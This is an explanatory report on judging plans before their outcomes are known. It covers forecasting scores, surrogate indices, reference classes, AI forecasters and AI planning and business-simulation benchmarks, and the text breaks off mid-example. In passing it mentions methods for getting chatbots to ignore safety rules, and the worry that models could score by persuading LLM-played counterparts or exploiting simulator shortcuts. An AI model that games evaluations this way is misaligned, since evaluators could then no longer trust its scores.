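Readers seem to be better at rejecting weak plans than at choosing among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81% to 82% of the time for the poorer applications, but 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. More expert reviewers did no better. The difference is partly due to where the cut-off lies, because two reviewers can give a poor application quite different scores and still both reject it. That level of agreement is still enough for someone who needs to discard the worst half of the applications.

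Reading a plan can reveal some of its faults. Suppose the medical research group plans to recruit 300 patients in its first year from a hospital that sees 100 a year. It will compare their blood with that of healthy volunteers, but the plan doesn't specify who will find the volunteers. The budget covers two years of storage, but the plan needs three. A careful reader or a language model can find the contradiction, the missing step and the broken constraint without knowing anything about the disease. But finding these faults doesn't show whether the corrected plan would work.

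Other faults are visible only to a reader who knows or looks up the right fact. One of the AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested relied on a dataset that did not exist, and another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information it needed. The people who tried to carry out these ideas had to change the experiments as a result. A reviewer could have found both problems in advance with a few minutes of searching, and a language model with internet access could make such checks routine.

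The research group's most important assumption is that the disease leaves a trace in the blood before symptoms appear. Nobody knows yet whether it does, which is why the programme is worth running. More reviewers or a longer rubric won't settle the question. A well-informed reader can judge how likely the assumption seems, and the group can test a few stored blood samples before committing three years to the programme.

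## Can predictions and early results stand in for the final outcome?

The medical research group can find out in less than three years whether its plan is going wrong. Programme A, the blood test, depends on several assumptions, and the group can turn each one into a prediction with a date and a probability. It should also decide in advance what would make each prediction true. People could argue about whether "we will have a promising marker" came true, so a better prediction is "one marker will show up in 80% of patients and at most 10% of healthy people."

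Suppose the group writes down four predictions before it starts, and has all the results after eighteen months:

| Prediction | Due | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospitals recruit 100 patients | Month 6 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| At least 95% of the stored samples are usable | Month 9 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A marker separates patients from healthy people | Month 15 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
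| The same marker shows up in blood that people gave before they had symptoms | Month 18 | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The group's Brier score, which is its average squared error, is 0.125, half what it would have got by always answering 50%. But the programme is in serious trouble, because a marker that appears only after the symptoms can't find the disease early. The Brier score counts all four predictions equally, although the whole plan depends on the last one.

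Adding easy predictions would hide the problem further. If the group had also given a 99% chance to sixteen near-certainties, such as the hospitals staying open, and all sixteen had come true, its score would have improved to 0.025 with the same plan. A funder can guard against this by choosing the questions itself and comparing the group's score with an outsider's on the same questions. It can also ask which predictions would end the programme if they proved wrong, and have the group test those first.

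Early predictions give planners much more feedback. Someone who leads ten programmes in a career gets ten final results, but twenty predictions per programme would add 200 scored forecasts. These forecasts aren't fully independent, since one broken freezer can make several fail at once. There should still be enough of them to show whether events the planner calls 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. They can't show whether the planner overlooked a better programme.

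### Combining early measures

A planner can also use early results to estimate the final one. Cancer researchers do this when they measure whether a drug shrinks tumours instead of waiting to see how long patients live. They call tumour size a surrogate, which is another name for a proxy measure. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measures into one estimate of a treatment's long-term effect. They need an experiment with early results, and a separate set of older records that contain both the early measures and the final outcome. The calculation has three steps:

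1. In the older records, estimate the average outcome of people with early measures *S* and background *X*. This estimate, μ(*S*, *X*), is the surrogate index.
2. Work out the index for each person in the experiment.
3. Compare the two groups in the experiment. If chance decided who got the treatment, then:

long-term effect ≈ average μ(*S*, *X*) of the treated − average μ(*S*, *X*) of the untreated

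For example, imagine a six-month trial of a drug from programme B. In older records, each extra point on a symptom scale at six months goes with 0.1 more years of independent life, and each extra 100 metres walked in six minutes goes with 0.5 more years. If the drug raises the symptom score by 4 points and the walking distance by 60 metres, the estimated effect is 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7 more years of independent life.

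The estimate is right only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the early measures. Once researchers know a person's early measures and background, knowing whether that person was treated should not help them predict the outcome. Clickbait breaks this assumption. Suppose a shop's older records come from informative advertisements, where people who click are usually interested and often buy. A clickbait advertisement gets many more clicks without making anyone more interested, so an index based on clicks overestimates sales. Athey and colleagues suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, which would reduce the error. Similarly, a drug that only dulled pain could improve symptom scores without slowing the disease.

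The older records must also be comparable, meaning that the same early measures predict the same average outcome in both sets of data. A link between walking distance and independence that held twenty years ago may no longer hold if patients now get better care at home.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Researchers had followed the participants for nine years, over which the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues calculated the index using records from three other places in California and only the first eighteen months of results from Riverside, and it gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early gain would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's effect faded.

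With only three months of results, however, the index gave 1.1 points. It settled near the right answer after about eighteen months, but a researcher at the time could not have known that eighteen months was enough. The Riverside data also failed a statistical test of comparability, although the mismatch was only about one percentage point. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. This is realistic for job training or drugs, because many people receive them, but the research group has no such records for choosing between whole research programmes.

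### Starting from similar projects

The group can probably find a few dozen finished programmes that resemble its own. In reference-class forecasting, a planner sets aside the details of the plan at first, collects similar past projects, and looks at how much they cost, how long they took and how often they succeeded. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned it into a procedure.

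The main evidence that planners need it comes from transport. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was about 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in seventy years. If the errors were due to bad luck, about as many projects should have cost less than estimated as cost more.

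Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes an early use of the method on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners expected the line to cost £255 million and had added about 25% for surprises, for a total of £320 million. Four out of five past rail projects had cost at most 57% more than their original estimate, so the city would have needed about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

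These overruns are strong evidence that ordinary estimates are too low, but not that correcting the estimates helps planners choose better projects. Flyvbjerg also argues that some promoters understate costs on purpose to get approval, and such a promoter can also pick past projects that make the new one look good. A small reference class also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 4 of 20 similar programmes produced a working blood test, the true success rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%.

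Even so, a group that gives its own programme a 70% chance would have to explain why it expects to do so much better than its predecessors. That explanation can't come from the reference class, because the forecast based on it is the same for a careful plan and a careless one. The forecast is most useful as a starting point for the planner to adjust for whatever is unusual about the plan.

### When nobody will ever know the answer

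Some questions never resolve, such as what programme B would have achieved if chosen. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful answers anyway. The method splits forecasters with good track records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to try to be accurate does best by trying to be accurate too.

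Forecasters could exploit the method by all answering zero, since their answers would match and they would all collect the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this stops working once people know that at least one forecaster is making a serious effort. Someone with rare information may also leave it out, assuming the other group doesn't have it. Larger groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

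Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the real outcome, and another that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier tournaments. A control group entered a lottery instead. On the main measure, the two groups with an incentive were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which also took account of how uncertain people said they were, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the real outcome.

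The method therefore seems to make people try about as hard as real scoring does, but a good score is evidence of accuracy only if the panel is right. Superforecasters know a lot about next month's oil price, so guessing their answer is a good way to estimate the real one. If a panel of medical researchers wrongly believed that the disease left a trace in the blood before symptoms, a forecaster who shared the mistake would score very well. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for questions about humanity's survival, where a shared mistake could go uncorrected for decades.

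Questions about alternatives also need careful wording. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a requirement than without one. Karger and colleagues instead asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to suppose that each policy started immediately, with everything else unchanged. The researchers consider the resulting ranking of policies sound in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the country did not adopt.

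Forecasts can also be checked against one another, without an outcome or a panel. Earlier, the research group gave programme A a 70% chance of producing a working test. But the test can't work unless the marker appears before symptoms, and the group gave that only a 60% chance. A programme can't be more likely to succeed than something it requires, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. If all four predictions in the table have to come true and they are independent, the programme's chance is at most about 30%.

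Forecasts for different periods should also fit together. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in every period, independently of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵀ*

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use nuclear war as an example. A 1% risk every year compounds to a 63% risk over a century. Adding the yearly risks wrongly gives 100%, and averaging them wrongly gives 1%. In the study, forecasters whose estimates for longer periods grew roughly as compounding requires also tended to be more accurate. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone who gives every event a probability of zero is perfectly consistent.

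### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Very few long-range forecasts have ever been scored. The foundation Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found little to learn from. *How feasible is long range forecasting* explains that the forecasts were often too vague or about things that are now hard to look up, and that the forecasters rarely stated how confident they were.

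Tetlock had avoided most of these problems by asking for probabilities about clearly defined events. In 1988 and 1997, 47 forecasters in all estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score all of these forecasts:

| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
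|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average rate for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The low scores look more impressive than they are, because most countries neither built nuclear weapons nor changed their borders. A better comparison is a forecaster who assigns every country the average rate of change, though this is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that rate in advance. Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly beat this standard at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border conflicts also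 beat it, but they did no better than the other forecasters.

The nuclear result depends on three events, the weapons tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were specialists, and most forecasters spent about an hour on all the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. So some forecasts can stay useful for 25 years, at least where the relevant facts, such as which countries have weapons programmes, change slowly. A start-up's market or a young field of research may change far too quickly for that.

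### AI forecasters in 2026

Skilled forecasters are scarce, and a funder can't easily hire a dozen of them to examine every assumption in every proposal. AI systems can cheaply answer thousands of questions about those assumptions, and on questions that resolve within months they are nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

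Other contests have had similar results. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

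A funder could therefore have an AI system estimate the chance that each assumption in a plan is true, compare the estimates with the planner's own, and ask about any large differences. But the systems' track record comes from forecasting public events in the near future, with plenty of news to draw on. They would have much less information about whether an unstudied blood marker exists, and nobody will know for decades how well today's systems forecast decades ahead.

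### Predicting which idea will work

In AI research, models have also learned to predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas that a conference paper had tested on the same benchmarks, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The model read descriptions of both ideas without their results and predicted which would win on more benchmarks.

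Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, even when it could search earlier papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model couldn't simply remember the answer. Wen and colleagues also checked for shortcuts and found that the model did not simply favour newer ideas or those with a famous laboratory's name attached, though it leaned slightly towards longer descriptions.

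The comparison with people was much smaller, with groups of five researchers judging 45 pairs in their own fields and spending about nine minutes each per pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs, slightly worse than guessing, while the model was right on 29. With so few pairs, the gap could be chance. Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated research, and it was right 64% of the time. That is a better sign for planning, because those ideas had not been selected for working well enough to get into a conference.

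Smaller models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without such training. They left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are the hardest to predict. They also drew the training and test ideas from the same years instead of testing only on newer ideas, so the model may have already read about some of the test results. Wen and colleagues' test is stricter on this point.

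A laboratory with a hundred ideas and enough computing power for ten experiments could use such a model to decide what to try first. But the model predicts only benchmark scores, and an idea can score well on a benchmark without being worth much. The models also learned from thousands of finished comparisons, which were available because many AI experiments take only days or weeks. The medical research group would need a similar archive of three-year programmes, including unpublished failures.

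## How do AI benchmarks score plans in puzzles and simulated worlds?

The medical research group's plan depends on facts that nobody knows yet. In a puzzle, the designer has written down all the relevant facts, so a program can check a plan before anyone carries it out. Many early planning benchmarks for language models used puzzles of this kind. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different systems.)

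### Plans that a program can check

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues first released in 2022, includes hundreds of problems about stacking blocks. In a small problem of this type, blocks A and B stand on a table and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. This plan works:

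1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

Even this problem takes some foresight. Someone who clears A and puts it straight onto B achieves half the goal, but then has to take A off B again before putting B on C.

The checking program keeps a list of facts, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". At each step it checks whether the facts allow the move, and if they do, it updates the list. A plan that begins by picking up A fails at once, because C is on top of it. A plan passes if every move is allowed and the final list includes both "A is on B" and "B is on C". The check takes a fraction of a second and accepts any valid plan, and its result doesn't depend on luck or opinion.

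GPT-4 solved about a third of the block problems. When researchers disguised the problems by replacing words like "stack" with unrelated ones, leaving the logic unchanged, it solved almost none. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites PlanBench as evidence that apparent planning may be retrieval of familiar material. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. For about two years, therefore, the ordinary problems have been too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

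TravelPlanner, which Jian Xie and colleagues released in 2024, is closer to everyday planning. A request might be for a three-day trip for two people on a fixed budget, with a hotel that accepts pets. The model looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in a database and writes an itinerary. A program then checks the itinerary against the request and common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant every night. An itinerary fails if it breaks any one condition, which helps explain why GPT-4 passed only 0.6% of the time.

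Later that year, Yilun Hao and colleagues reported that o1-preview produced valid itineraries for about 10% of requests, even when given all the necessary information. Their own system did so for 94%. It used a language model only to translate each request into formal constraints, and a conventional solver then searched for an itinerary that met them all. If people can write down all the rules of a problem, the language model may not need to do the planning itself.

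PlanBench and TravelPlanner score plans without carrying them out, whereas Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan in their running-total experiment and scored only execution. They also inserted wrong totals into the record of a model's previous turns and measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. Among models that answered without reasoning, larger ones were no less affected by these errors than smaller ones, but models that reasoned first were unaffected.

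ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests planning and acting together. Its small games on a coloured grid come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Such games also lack most of what makes slow plans difficult. A move changes the screen at once, players lose very little when an attempt fails, and every level has a solution. Players can also learn the rules by trial and error, which Arnold's exercise with Baba Is You forbids.

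### Running a company for 500 days

In a simulated world, the results of a decision can come late without making researchers wait, since a computer can simulate a year of business in minutes or hours. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a language model in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The model runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

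Each simulated week, the model can use 34 tools any number of times to set prices, buy advertising, fund development, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also write its own programs and search a database of orders, payments and cancellations. But at the start of every week, Chen and colleagues clear its record of what it has done, leaving only the instructions and a file of notes that the model writes.

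The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the model can discover only by paying for market research. Every customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which is higher at higher prices. People subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, and cancel if no subscription on offer is still good enough. The model can't see these thresholds or how satisfied anyone is, so it has to infer them from who joins, who leaves and what people complain about. Customers' tastes also drift, the economy rises and falls, and competitors bring out better products.

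Suppose NovaMind has been spending $6,000 a day on improvements for its main group of customers, and the model stops this on day 200 to save money. The dates below are invented, but the chain of events follows the simulator's rules:

- **Day 201.** NovaMind spends $6,000 a day less. Nobody leaves because of the cut, since the product is as good as it was the day before.
- **Day 230.** A competitor launches something better, and customers now expect more for their money. NovaMind's product falls short for some of them, but most have already paid for the month.
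- **Days 230 to 260.** The disappointed customers cancel as their monthly bills come due. Each cancellation damages NovaMind's reputation in that group, and some of the damage spreads to related groups.
- **After day 260.** The same advertising budget attracts fewer new customers, because people are less willing to try a company with a poor reputation.

For a month, stopping the improvements seems to have saved $180,000 without doing any harm. When customers start to leave, the database records who left and when, but not why. The price, an outage or a weak economy could also explain the departures, and some customers cancel at random whatever the company does. By day 260, the model's record has been cleared eight times since the decision, so the model can recover its reason for stopping the improvements only if it wrote the reason down. The same cut on day 480 might have been sensible, because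 few of its consequences would have arrived before the simulation ended.

### Beaten by a simple rule

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each, and ranked them by their best run. Three finished above the $1 million they started with:

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
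| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Best of the other 13 models | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

Across all models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rule that beat every model keeps its prices fixed, develops and advertises the product for a single group of customers, and adds capacity as usage grows. It does no market research and doesn't negotiate with large customers. However, the comparison favours the rule. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it in the simulated world they used to test the models, and kept the best. The rule also has the best advertising channel for its customers built in, while the models have to work this out from their sales. A fairer test would remove that information and run the rule in worlds that weren't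 used to tune it.

An earlier version of the benchmark gave very different figures. According to *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, the better of two runs by Claude Fable 5 ended with $47.1 million, and neither run went bankrupt. Either the simulation or its settings changed between versions, or luck can move a result by tens of millions of dollars. Either way, comparing scores across versions would be a mistake.

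Chen and colleagues also looked for early signs of good management. Every week they asked each model to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. During the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weaker models. These forecasts are similar to the dated predictions a research group can write down, and they show within weeks whether a model understands its company. The researchers also counted how often the models' notes contained the word "if", as a sign of planning for different scenarios. This measure is less convincing because a model could easily raise the count without planning any better.

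### Vending machines, football clubs and beer

Other simulations differ in what they hide and how long results take. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, each starting with $500. He et al. point out that results in the original *Vending-Bench* come quickly, since a badly chosen price lowers sales the next day.

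YC-Bench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, gives a model $200,000, eight employees and a year to run a start-up that completes contracts for clients. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the model accepts one of their contracts, the work grows to at least three times what they advertised, so the company almost always misses the deadline. These clients pay well, and the only way to identify them is to notice which contracts keep failing. The model sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes. Five of 12 models made a profit on average, and three of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, finished with more than $1 million.

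*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest of these simulations. A model manages a football club for 20 simulated years, and the club's board can dismiss it. The model never learns how good any player really is, because every scout has a permanent bias. Young players and better facilities take years to improve results. In one world, the models' ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with their final ranking, compared with 0.78 for their ranking after 15 years. The model that led after both five and ten years finished twelfth of 15.

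The football market also shows that frequent feedback may not be enough. When a model offers too little for a player, the selling club refuses at once. Yet the typical model needed 30 offers for every player it bought, and the best needed nine. A script that could see the sellers' hidden prices needed one. The models had hundreds of refusals to learn from, but each refusal raised the price the seller wanted.

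*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates an export business using real listings from the trading site Alibaba.com. The model starts with $80,000 and has to pay for goods before it is clear whether they will sell. Waiting also costs money because the shop has fixed daily expenses. The 15 models ended with averages between $20,856 and $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money. The best strategy that human experts designed, using only information available to the models, finished with $436,195.

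Yang and colleagues have a language model play the retailer in the beer game for 25 weeks. Orders and deliveries take time, as in the version for people, but the other three firms follow fixed rules. Customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 units in week 2. The results depended heavily on how the researchers organised the model's work. Of the nine methods, letting several copies of a model discuss each order gave the lowest costs with DeepSeek-V3 (about 19,400) and the highest with GPT-4.1 (about 54,700). Comparing these costs with those of Sterman's human teams would be unfair, because in those teams four people ordered from one another and could all add to the swings.

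| | Hidden from the model | Wait for results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Customer demand, how suppliers will behave | Often a day | Final bank balance, average of 5 runs |
| YC-Bench | Which clients are dishonest | A week or more per contract | Final funds, average of 3 runs |
| CEO-Bench | Customers' thresholds, competitors' plans | Weeks to months | Final cash, best of 3 runs |
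| FM-Bench | Players' ability, sellers' lowest prices | Up to several years | A formula for trophies and the club's value, average of 3 runs |
| Business Arena | True demand, competitors' intentions | Delivery time, then time to sell | Final net worth, average of 10 runs |
| Beer game | Future demand, the other firms' rules | About three weeks | Total cost |

The choice of score affects what counts as a good plan. CEO-Bench counts only cash, so a company with thousands of loyal customers on day 500 scores the same as one with no customers and the same bank balance. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420. That is a reasonable way to maximize cash on day 500, but not to build a lasting company.

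Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting the club's value as well as its trophies, but then they have to decide how much each is worth. Their formula includes a term for trophies and other honours:

18 × ln(1 + *H*/60)

*H* is the number of honours points, and a league title is worth 100. With no other honours, one title adds 17.7 points to the score and ten titles add 51.7. A different formula could change the ranking even if the models played the same way. Wang and colleagues fixed their formula before the scored runs, so they couldn't choose it to favour a particular model.

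### Fixed rules or a language model

A benchmark's designers also have to decide how to determine the consequences of a model's actions. Chen and colleagues used fixed rules for almost everything in CEO-Bench. They criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the suppliers, because such a supplier may reward promises that no real business would accept. A model could then score well by being persuasive. Fixed rules also make it much easier for other researchers to repeat a run and find out why something happened.

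The disadvantage is that fixed rules can reward only what their designers thought of. NovaMind's product is represented only by a number for quality, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to grade ideas for changing the product. A model that invented a feature every customer wanted would gain nothing from it. This is like testing how well the medical research group runs programme A or B without letting it propose programme C, which might be better than both.

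Models might also exploit the rules. Pan and colleagues tested several possible shortcuts in five areas by comparing a sensible policy with careless or crude ones while leaving the rest of the strategy unchanged. The sensible policy did better in all five. Choosing products by evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two crude policies, buying in bulk without research and buying only the cheapest goods. Pricing to cover all costs earned $50,300 more than charging extreme prices. These results make high scores more credible, although a model may still find a shortcut that nobody tested.

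### Luck and baselines

The result of a single run depends on both skill and luck, and three runs are too few to separate them reliably. A model that goes bankrupt in a third of its runs over the long term has a 26% chance of going bankrupt at least twice in three runs. One bankruptcy for Claude Fable 5 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 manages risk better.

Ranking by the best run also favors risky strategies. For example, a model that always finishes with $5 million would have a higher average than one that finishes with $11 million a third of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt, which would average only $3.7 million. But if each model gets three runs, the riskier one has a 70% chance of having the higher best result. People choosing a model to run a company would usually care more about its average result and how often it fails.

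Pan and colleagues' ten runs per model are much better. When they split the runs into two sets of five, the model rankings from the two sets had a correlation of about 0.90. But all ten runs used the same simulated world, so a model might score well only because it suits that world. Wang and colleagues used three worlds with different random events and found that some models' scores varied far more between worlds than others' did. Kimi K2.6 scored almost the same in all three, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 37 with a standard deviation of 23 points.

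Scores also need a baseline for comparison. In FM-Bench, every model beat a hand-written management script, which averaged 17 points, while in CEO-Bench none beat the simple rule. One team may have written a better baseline, so these results don't show that models find it easier to run a football club than a software company. Wang and colleagues also provide an upper reference point, a script that sees all the hidden information but acts through the same tools. It averaged 95.5 points and Claude Fable 5 averaged 90.9, so the model lost surprisingly little by not seeing players' true ability. A better strategy than the script's might score much higher, though.

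Human comparisons are rare. Wang and colleagues had six first-time players try FM-Bench. Four permanently lost their jobs in the game before its 20 simulated years were up. The better of the other two scored 74.6, level with the weaker models. The players spent 1.5 to 10 hours on the game and were not professional managers, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with experienced planners. Some players did things the models rarely did, such as working out standing rules for themselves and abandoning a failing policy.

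### Telling the plan from its execution

A final total doesn't show whether a model planned badly or failed to follow a good plan, but the model's notes can help distinguish the two. In one YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether the company could finish a contract in time, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any. It averaged seven contracts at once, and two of its three runs ended in bankruptcy. In FM-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 noted in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. It made a similar note in year 19 but still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

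The totals alone don't distinguish a model that can't work out a good rule from one that works out a good rule but doesn't follow it. The two problems call for different training, although one could argue that a rule a model drops after one turn was never really its plan. The first model needs to learn how to plan, while the second needs to become more consistent.

Yang and colleagues test business plans in a simulated company. Before the run begins, the model decides how many staff the company will employ, how much risk to take, which projects to accept and when each will start and finish. The simulator then carries out the whole plan without further input from the model, so a low score can't come from careless execution. But the model also can't revise the plan when a project goes badly, and knowing when to do so is an important part of managing a long plan.

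Pan and colleagues trace profits and losses back to individual decisions. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash worked out the full delivery cost of a product before pricing it for Brazil, and made a margin of 31.5%. It underestimated the delivery cost of another product and lost 37% on the sale. The total profit alone would not have shown that the same model did both. This method works well for a sale, but less well for a decision such as building a reputation, which has a small effect on hundreds of later sales.

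Researchers can measure such indirect effects by replaying a decision, as the FOCUS programme did in its simulated worlds. Pan and colleagues can save the whole simulated market together with the model's files and conversation. If researchers replay both options many times and have the same model take over afterwards, the average difference in results shows how much the decision matters for that model. A clever but difficult plan may still score lower than a simple one if the model can't carry it out.

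Replays can be expensive. Suppose final cash in CEO-Bench varies with a standard deviation of $4 million, and researchers want to detect a decision worth $1 million. With the usual 80% power, they need about 250 runs with each option. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in computing fees, so 500 full runs at that price would cost about $130,000. Starting each replay from the middle would cost less. Giving both options the same random events would also save money, because more of the luck cancels out and fewer runs are needed.

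### Different winners in different worlds

The evidence is mixed on whether these simulations all measure a general ability to plan. If they did, the same models should lead in each of them. Claude Fable 5 came first among the models in both CEO-Bench and FM-Bench, but in Vending-Bench 2 it averaged about $5,700, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged almost $11,000. In CEO-Bench, the best run by Opus 4.7 ended with only $70,620. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 15 models in Business Arena, but went bankrupt in two of three YC-Bench runs, where it wrote almost no notes.

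Luck may explain part of this. The software around a model also matters, because it determines what the model remembers and how it acts. Chen and colleagues reran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code and Codex, two tools for programmers. Both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and ended with less money. The researchers suspect that the tools' instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused this. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its software.

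Andon Labs has also tested models on real businesses, with real rather than simulated customers. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses in November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) that all 15 lost money. One business printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra, which sold nothing, came first with an average loss of $89.

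Ranking new businesses by profit after three days favours those that spend least and can't show which would have become profitable with more time. Claude Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run was down to about $626,000 on day 30 but finished with $12.6 million.

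## How do AI systems do on real work that has no quick check?

Much professional work produces nothing as easy to score as a new online business's bank balance after three days. When an AI model drafts a research plan, for example, an experienced person has to read it and judge its quality. That is slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly tested AI systems on work that a program can check. The best-known measure from such tests is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025.

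### Measuring tasks by the hour

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. "Length" means how long skilled people need for the task, not how long the model takes. METR calculates the horizon in three steps:

1. Ask people with relevant expertise to do each task, and time those who succeed.
2. Give the model the same tasks, and record each success as 1 and each failure as 0.
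3. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and find where it crosses 50%.

METR uses a logistic curve, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵏ*)

Here *t* is the time people need, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *k* that make the model's actual results most likely. Suppose an invented model gets these results:

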